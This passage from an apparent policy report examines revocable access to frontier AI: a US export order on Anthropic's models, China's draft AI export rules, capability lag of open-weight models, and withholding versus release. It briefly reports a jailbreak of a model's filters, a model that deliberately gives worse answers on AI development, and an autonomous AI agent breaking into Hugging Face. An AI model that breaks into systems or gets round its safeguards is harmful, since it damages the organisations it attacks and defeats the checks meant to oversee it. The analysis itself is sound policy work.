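The government never fully explained its reasons publicly. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations that were circulating. Some people thought Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the order as a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had begun when the company tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The third explanation was the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found.

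The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation, because Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. But barring foreigners is a strange response to a jailbreak, which an American criminal can use as easily as a foreign criminal can. The South Korean story would explain the focus on foreigners but not why the order covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the general public. None of this proves a hidden motive. Froman points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials who wanted to stop a model quickly had to use powers meant for something else. Export controls were one of the few available, and they are designed to deal with foreigners.

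Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the government had at first offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

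The government has a reasonable case. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters that Anthropic expected somebody to break one day. An official who hears on a Friday that researchers have bypassed the filters can't know by that evening whether the bypass is trivial. A suspension can be reversed, unlike an attack on a power grid. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who are mostly critical of the order, accept that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use them.

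That argument justifies a pause of a few days better than it justifies this order. Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce what was in Amazon's report, and government testers could probably have checked this within a week. The fear of foreign military intelligence also came from a rule tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreigner. A company also can't start fixing a problem until it knows exactly what the government objects to.

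The directive also reversed the Commerce Department's long-standing view that remote use isn't an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it didn't already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled, arguing in part that it went beyond what the law allowed. If the government's reading of the law is right, it can treat any foreigner's use of an American model as an export and require a licence for it.

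For countries that rely on American models, the stated reason for lifting the order may be as worrying as the order itself. Bove (2026) reported Lutnick as saying that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only that the model was secure, but a foreign ministry could take this to mean that access depends on alignment with US interests, which include tariffs, military bases and votes at the United Nations.

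### China's draft export rules

Four months later, China proposed almost the opposite limits. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, banning some exports entirely and requiring a licence for others. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, central government or critical infrastructure.

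For large models, the commerce ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces a long set of answers in which the ministry's spokesperson applied this test to the main ways of selling AI abroad. For a model in the licensed category, the results are roughly these:

| How people abroad get the technology | Treatment under the draft |
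|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already published openly | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| A Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Other installation on computers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The US order in June treated a foreigner's API request as an export. China's draft does not, so Chinese companies can keep selling access worldwide while the government monitors where the weights go. This is close to a national policy of structured access, since foreigners can use the models but the ability to cut them off stays in China.

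The draft is oddly lenient about open release. A Chinese company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign ministry's own servers, but it gets an automatic licence to publish the weights for the whole world. The abandoned American Diffusion Framework had a similar gap. China at least requires a filing first, so its government could later start refusing some.

The official reasons involve both proliferation and commerce. The ministry said that non-state or malicious groups could use the most dangerous tools against critical infrastructure, and an industry researcher told the Global Times that the listing was a new measure to prevent proliferation. In the same article, Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, argued that updating the list would help keep certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". A foreign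 buyer who is refused can't easily tell which motive was the reason.

The draft also rewards countries that join a Chinese-backed institution. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports needed for joint projects among members of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A country outside the organisation could presumably still apply for a licence, but it would have less claim to a quick answer.

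Under the API exemption, export law as drafted would not block foreign access, but the exemption does not guarantee supply. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the draft, described options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The October draft is much milder than such restrictions, but it shows only what the ministries wanted at that time.

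The registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, exporters of the listed technologies must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, even for exports already under way, according to the announcement reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted the same day that people could download Z.AI's newest model. So the rule did not stop Chinese companies from publishing weights in its first week. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

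### Leverage and its side effects

Critics of revocable access think it may end up spreading the capabilities that it is supposed to contain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more a country relies on a foreign model, the more it loses if somebody switches the model off.
2. The supplier's government can use that loss as a threat, and not only to enforce safety rules.
3. Other governments can see this coming, so they turn to models that nobody abroad can switch off.
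4. Those are models with open weights or models built at home, and no outside provider filters or monitors their use.

A supplier that cuts off access too freely, or seems likely to, pushes countries towards AI that it can't control at all.

Froman compares American control over Fable 5 with China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. He writes that governments outside the United States have to choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-source ones, largely from China, which are somewhat less capable and carry their own risks. He expects some to choose independence even if it means worse technology. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* also says that countries have a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners.

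Whether a country switches depends on how much worse the alternative is and how much a cut-off would hurt. Suppose a health ministry values a year's use of the best closed model at $100 million and of an open-weight model on its own servers at $85 million. Suddenly losing the closed model would cost it $400 million in cancelled treatment and rushed software changes. The closed model is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is below 3.75% a year. Before June 2026, most ministries would probably have put the chance well below that. Afterwards, a cautious official could easily put it higher, and the best open models were also getting closer to the closed ones.

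The last step of the critics' argument is less certain. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't create a new danger, because any criminal can download it too. The ministry's staff can misuse the model without a provider noticing, but most of the effect on proliferation is indirect. More users mean more money and political support for companies that publish weights. A government that runs its own model also needs chips and engineers, which it can later use for more ambitious projects.

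Very few countries could build a frontier model, whatever they thought of Washington. The danger is greatest with rich, mid-sized countries, where some people wanted their own models long before June. The proposal for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", for example, dates from 2025. The directive gave supporters of independence a better argument, but it did not cause the whole movement.

Turning to Chinese models doesn't fully remove the dependence. Gradient Flow advises against assuming that future Chinese models will be available abroad immediately and with downloadable weights. A country can keep the copies it already has, but they gradually become outdated, and it would need someone's permission to get the next generation.

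Defenders of revocable access reply that handing over model weights gives up the main means of control. Once fifty governments have the weights, a provider can't repair the filters or shut the model down. Without the threat of withdrawal, it also can't enforce the safety commitments that governments made in exchange for access. And a government that wants irrevocable access might be planning something that would lead a supplier to revoke it.

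This reply is a convincing defence of having a switch, but it doesn't justify letting one government decide when and why to use it. A supplier could promise to use the switch only to stop dangerous uses, and not to punish a country in a dispute over something like fishing rights. Such a promise would be hard to make believable, because the same engineers would cut off access in either case, using the same computers.

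A provider can also withdraw access partially, sometimes in ways that are hard for customers to see. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that at its launch Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. That may be a sensible precaution against proliferation, but a country hoping to reduce its dependence on foreigners by using a foreign model to train its own engineers would get poor help with building such models, even though its account remained open.

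### Who should hold the switch

A supply guarantee is the easiest remedy to draft. A contract could promise 90 days' notice, written reasons, and continued service from an older model during a dispute. An emergency clause would let the provider act faster when it had evidence of serious misuse. Continued service from an older model is probably the most useful of these terms. In June, Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 ended up sending suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 and leaving the rest with Fable 5. If the government had asked for this arrangement on the first day, a hospital using the model to draft discharge letters might hardly have noticed.

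But a company's guarantee binds only the company. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and had to obey the order anyway. The guarantee would have to come from the American government, perhaps in a treaty. American policy on AI exports has changed several times in under two years, though, so a foreign government might reasonably doubt that the next administration would honor the guarantee.

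A reserve supply would rely less on trust. An AI equivalent of the nuclear fuel bank could hold prepaid computing capacity and a reasonably good model in a neutral country. The model wouldn't have to be the newest, since a reserve only has to keep essential services going. However, the June order covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports, so an American model held abroad could still be subject to American law. The bank would then need a waiver from Washington or a model from elsewhere. It could use open weights, which would add almost nothing to proliferation because they are already public.

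Several countries could also share control over access to a model. Under Forethought's plan, for example, six of the nine founding members would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. This protects well against one member stealing or misusing the model, but it does little for a member who fears being cut off. Any four members could refuse to unlock the weights, and the country that hosts the computers could always turn off the electricity. The cryptography that prevents unauthorized use can't force anyone to keep the model running.

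Shared control over withdrawal therefore has to rest on procedure. One workable rule might let the provider or its government suspend a country at once, but only for 14 days unless an international panel agreed to an extension. Requiring the panel to approve every suspension in advance would be too slow in an emergency. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to show the panel its evidence to extend them. Panel members would need to see details of the jailbreak, which are themselves dangerous information. A powerful government could still ignore the panel, but it would then be openly breaking an agreement, which is more embarrassing than using a vague power at home.

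The provider could also place a locked copy of the model in the recipient's country. It would ship a sealed server that decrypts the weights only inside its processors and stops working unless it regularly receives a new key. The recipient's medical records would stay in the country, and its hospitals wouldn't lose access immediately in a dispute with the provider. The division of risk depends on how often the server needs a new key. Daily keys would leave the recipient hardly safer than with an API, while yearly keys may let someone who finds a universal jailbreak use it for almost a year. An interval of something like three months might suit a tutoring or translation model, but it would be far too long for one that can break into company networks.

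The lock also has to withstand attacks by the government that owns the machine. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken earlier hardware protections of this kind, and a government could put its best engineers to work on the machine for years. The provider could keep its own guards and staff at the site. China's draft similarly favours clouds that Chinese companies run themselves abroad, where the ministry considers the risks relatively controllable. This arrangement protects the weights fairly well, but the provider can still cut the customer off as easily as before.

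For ordinary public services, a backup provider is probably both the best protection against a cut-off and the cheapest. Gradient Flow suggests that anyone whose product depends on a Chinese open model should keep one, and the same advice applies to a ministry that uses an American API. If the health ministry in the earlier example kept a second model tested and ready, a cut-off might cost it $100 million instead of $400 million. It could then sensibly stay with the better closed model as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off was below 15%, four times the previous figure. A supplier that helps its customers prepare a backup loses some leverage over them, but it also gives them less reason to build a rival.

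A backup is of little use to a power company that needs Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers do, because there may be no equally capable substitute. Such a company most needs to know in advance what would make it lose access. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, and Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Foreign customers would also need some way to be heard when a decision affects them. The United States and China, although rivals, set up a channel in September 2026 to discuss incidents with advanced AI, and countries that run their hospitals on American models have at least as good a reason to ask for one.

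## How long capabilities can be withheld and what the delay is worth

A supplier that withholds its best model from a country, or cuts off the country's existing access, rarely keeps the capability out of that country permanently. Another developer eventually builds a comparable model, and some developers publish the weights. Withholding therefore mostly delays access. The Collaborative could also delay access deliberately, by giving its members each new capability some months after it first appears. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how soon attackers would get the capability anyway and on what defenders do in the meantime.

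### How training gets cheaper

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published, copied or stole a model, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons for this. The first is that chips improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years. The second is that algorithms improve. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

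These gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer with a constant budget gets a better model each year. Leading developers can therefore stay ahead while their older capabilities spread to everyone else.

Ho and colleagues cited an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls tenfold every two years. If a training run costs C₀ today, the cost of matching it after *t* years is

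C(t) = C₀ × 10^(−t/2).

Suppose a $100 million training run produces the first model that can plan an attack on a power grid. A company could train an equivalent model for $10 million after two years, and a university group could do it for $1 million after four. By then, the original laboratory could spend another $100 million to train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The laboratory would probably also be the first to find the next dangerous capability, which is why Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the biggest spenders most closely.

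The tenfold rate describes the past and may not continue. One example from Pilz and colleagues matches it. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues' trends for chips and image recognition together imply that the cost falls nearly thirteenfold every two years. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed halves about every eight months. With the same progress in chips, the cost would fall about sixteenfold every two years.

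Recent models suggest the fall may now be faster. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and scores 142 on a combined index of capability. Z.AI's GLM-4.7, released ten months later, scores 145 with less than a seventh of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall roughly elevenfold in a year, before counting cheaper chips. But this comparison relies on rough estimates for models from two companies, and distillation may account for part of the difference. A fall of ten to twenty times every two years is probably a fair current estimate. If it were tenfold every year, the university group in the example would need to wait only two years.

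### Capability lag in late 2026

Open-weight models now catch up quickly, mostly because well-funded companies train near the frontier at the same time as the leaders, sometimes with the help of distillation, and then publish the weights. Once they do, nobody else has to pay for training. Falling costs can't explain such short lags, because at the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, the price of a training run falls by only about a quarter in three months.

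*Frontier AI Regulation* predicted in 2023 that competitors would match a new result within one to two years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a much shorter time for models that anyone can download. He measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score on an index to the day the weights of a model with that score became public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, about three months, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

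This lag hasn't shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, after an earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different method, comparing the length of tasks each kind of model can complete, and put the lag at about 4.4 months.

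The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identifies Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 in October. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

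The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a slightly lower figure in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested only two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

#### Why the figures differ

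The estimates range from three months to seven, but they measure different things and don't necessarily conflict. Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the kind of task. On 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a web page, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that were four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of that kind and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

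Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to use one set of tests for models from different years, because tests go out of date. An old test may be too easy to separate two strong models, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the gap. In July, the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark that, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures the ability to turn known software flaws into complete attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In Moonshot's own test of the same kind of skill, Kimi K3 scored about the same as it had in the institutes' test, but K3.1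 Pro reached 81%. If the two tests are comparable, an open-weight model passed the American average within four months.

All these figures measure time from when a closed model appears, and Raschka counts only models that the public could use. The leading laboratories may have had the same capability privately for some time before that. Defenders would get a longer head start if laboratories told them about the capability during that period.

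A supplier can use the lag as a rough rule for deciding what to share. Offering a country API access to a five-month-old model probably gives a capable attacker little that he couldn't already download, at least for general abilities. For hacking, the supplier might want to wait eight months. The rule assumes that attackers can run the open model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, although a patient user could manage with fewer. The rule also doesn't account for novices, who might find an API much easier to use than a downloaded model, though the downloaded model may not refuse their requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 came within a few months of closed models on hacking and biology, and refused none of the dangerous tasks.

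### Whom withholding delays

Some people outside the leading laboratories find substitutes for a withheld model much faster than others, and an average lag hides this difference. An intelligence service can steal weights, distill a model or buy access through a middleman. A hospital with two computer technicians can't do most of this, and wouldn't be allowed to. Withholding a model may therefore delay the hospital for longer than the intelligence service.

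*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory deciding how to release a finished dual-use AI model. The decision affects sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic adversaries who attack only when it is easy, and defenders scattered over many organisations. If the laboratory keeps control, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute that is good enough for their purpose. Commey assumes that their chance of finding one stays constant, with yearly rates λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the illustrative baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so these adversaries wait about a year and defenders about a year and five months.

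Commey proves that, on these assumptions, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). At the baseline rates, about 50% of defenders but only 39% of sophisticated adversaries would still lack one after a year. If both groups find the model equally useful, releasing it at the start therefore helps defenders more.

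It does most of all for the opportunists, who would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves. Commey is careful to say that his result doesn't make release the better choice. To compare policies, he calculates the welfare from each policy *r* as

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r.

Here b_r is the flow of benefits, including privacy, competition and local control. H_r is the expected harm, which rises with opportunistic misuse and with the adversaries' advantage over the defenders. The term e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later years. I_r is a one-time cost, mainly for the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Commey compares four policies at the baseline and then in 2,048 other combinations of assumptions:

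| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with model safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Controlled access works best when many people would misuse an open model and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find a substitute. As the adversaries get faster, control delays them less but hinders defenders just as much, so in a simplified version of the model there is often a point beyond which open release is better. But if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, controlled access is better however fast the adversaries are. Safeguards on open-weight models can also be worthwhile, even though experts can remove them, because they deter some opportunists.

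The percentages in the table aren't probabilities, since they depend on which combinations Commey chose to try. When he allowed wider ranges, controlled access won 32.3% of the time, almost level with open weights that have model safeguards. The baseline also favours openness, because it assigns a benefit of 0.34 a year to open weights with safeguards and 0.08 to controlled access. Anyone who expects most of AI's benefits to come through APIs would reject those numbers. Commey calls them illustrative and lists six quantities nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how much harm the newly enabled attackers would do. The model is more useful for identifying what a government would need to find out than for choosing a policy.

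Model safeguards have hindered a defender in at least one real case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attacker with leading models through commercial APIs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code, so the staff finished the job with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, but a country with only API access would have had no alternative.

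#### How long a head start has to be

The second policy in the table is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This only helps if they protect their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the planned release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability that a typical defender finishes in time is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

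In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. They have a 42% chance of finishing in time with a three-month head start and a 70% chance with a year. Defenders who need two years on average have only a 10% chance with three months. Adversaries could also be much faster than Commey's baseline assumes. If they typically wait only three months, like the latest overall lag, λ_S is about 4, and even the baseline defenders have just a 38% chance with a year's head start. Commey warns against reading a release-date lag as the time a particular attacker needs, so the 38% figure is only a rough illustration. Still, speeding up repairs can clearly be worth more than extending the head start.

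### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a head start of this kind in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners, all based in the United States, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic predicted in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

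The prediction was about right. By October, GLM-5.3 was within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the partners had roughly half a year before anyone could download a model nearly as good.

Anthropic's Glasswing has found far more software flaws than maintainers have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, a repair rate of just over 4%. The true rate may be higher if some maintainers fixed flaws without updating the ledger, and many of the flaws may be minor. But somebody has to confirm each report, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Much of the world's shared software depends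 on a few volunteers, who don't get more time for this work when a model can find flaws in minutes.

A patch can also increase the risk for a while, because the makers of open software often publish a correction before it reaches users, and an attacker can read it to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacker could copy files from a victim's computer if the victim visited a malicious website. Lambert points out that the attacker would still have to set up that website and get people to visit it. The danger ends for each user when the update arrives, so it lasts longest where people have old machines or slow connections.

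Countries outside the project benefited somewhat, because a bank in Lagos uses much the same browsers and operating systems as a bank in New York, and a patch protects both if both install it. But nobody in the project was likely to examine a tax system that a local firm had written for one African government, or the software in a Bolivian waterworks. The people who run those systems needed the model themselves, but at the end of June foreign partners were still waiting for American approval to use Mythos 5. In Commey's terms, many of the slowest defenders did not get the head start, while the sophisticated adversaries kept looking for substitutes.

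A body like the Collaborative could have vouched for a few teams in each region, paid for their access, and sent engineers to help install the patches. Giving those teams access would have added some risk of leaks. That risk seems acceptable for a capability that was going to be public within months, but it would be much harder to accept for one that might otherwise stay secret for ten years.

### Non-proliferation or resilience

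People who mostly agree that AI can be dangerous disagree about how to use the delay. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues for non-proliferation. Governments already try to keep bomb material, nerve agents and dangerous pathogens away from terrorists, and have had considerable success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want similar treatment for AI that could help to make such weapons. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, laboratories would protect their weights against theft, and developers would build safeguards into their models and check who was asking for sensitive help. The three think rival powers could cooperate on this, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have a biological weapon.

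Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Her main argument is based on falling costs. Controlling a capability may be practical while it takes a $100 million training run. By the formula above, the same capability would cost $10,000 after eight years, and a government would have to supervise an enormous number of ordinary computers to contain it. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer", and she would use it to prepare for everyone having the capability.

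Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that non-proliferation can itself make society more fragile, because it concentrates powerful AI in a few companies and leaves everyone else dependent on those companies' controls never failing. They also doubt that a model is the right place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, while an email filter or a browser can catch the fraud later. They would put the effort into many such defences, which also work against human attackers.

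Resilience takes time to build, so its supporters benefit from a delay, and supporters of non-proliferation have no reason to oppose faster patching. Pilz and colleagues recommend both resilience and non-proliferation. They want developers to be cautious about publishing weights so that governments have time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also accept that governments may have to restrict a capability for longer if no defence works.

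They disagree partly about facts, including how far policy could lengthen the lag. Toner treats the spread of capabilities as nearly inevitable, but a three-month lag partly reflects decisions by a few companies to publish their weights. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese laboratories had published nothing, the lag might have been closer to six months. Chip controls might lengthen it further, but nobody has shown how to extend a delay of months to the decades that lasting non-proliferation would require.

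The value of delay also depends on how much harm open models do, and the evidence is only starting to come in. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 was already about as capable, though Epoch AI's scores put it slightly lower, and little had visibly changed since its release. Within weeks, there was a rush of reports of serious flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his opinion but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly and turbulent period. The reports probably reflect both growing danger and defenders finally finding old flaws. So far this looks more like the hard but manageable adjustment that supporters of resilience expect than like a catastrophe, but a few months of experience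 can't rule out a much worse attack later.

The strongest reason to treat some capabilities differently is that defenders can't fix everything the way they fix software. A company can send a patch to a billion phones overnight, even if some owners take months to install it. Vaccines can't be distributed that way, and developing, testing and manufacturing one takes months at best. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Screening DNA orders and improving ventilation would help against many pathogens, but not much once a new disease was spreading quickly. A six-month delay in biology might therefore be worth little unless governments could extend it, whereas six months in cybersecurity might be enough to fix the worst flaws if maintainers had the staff.
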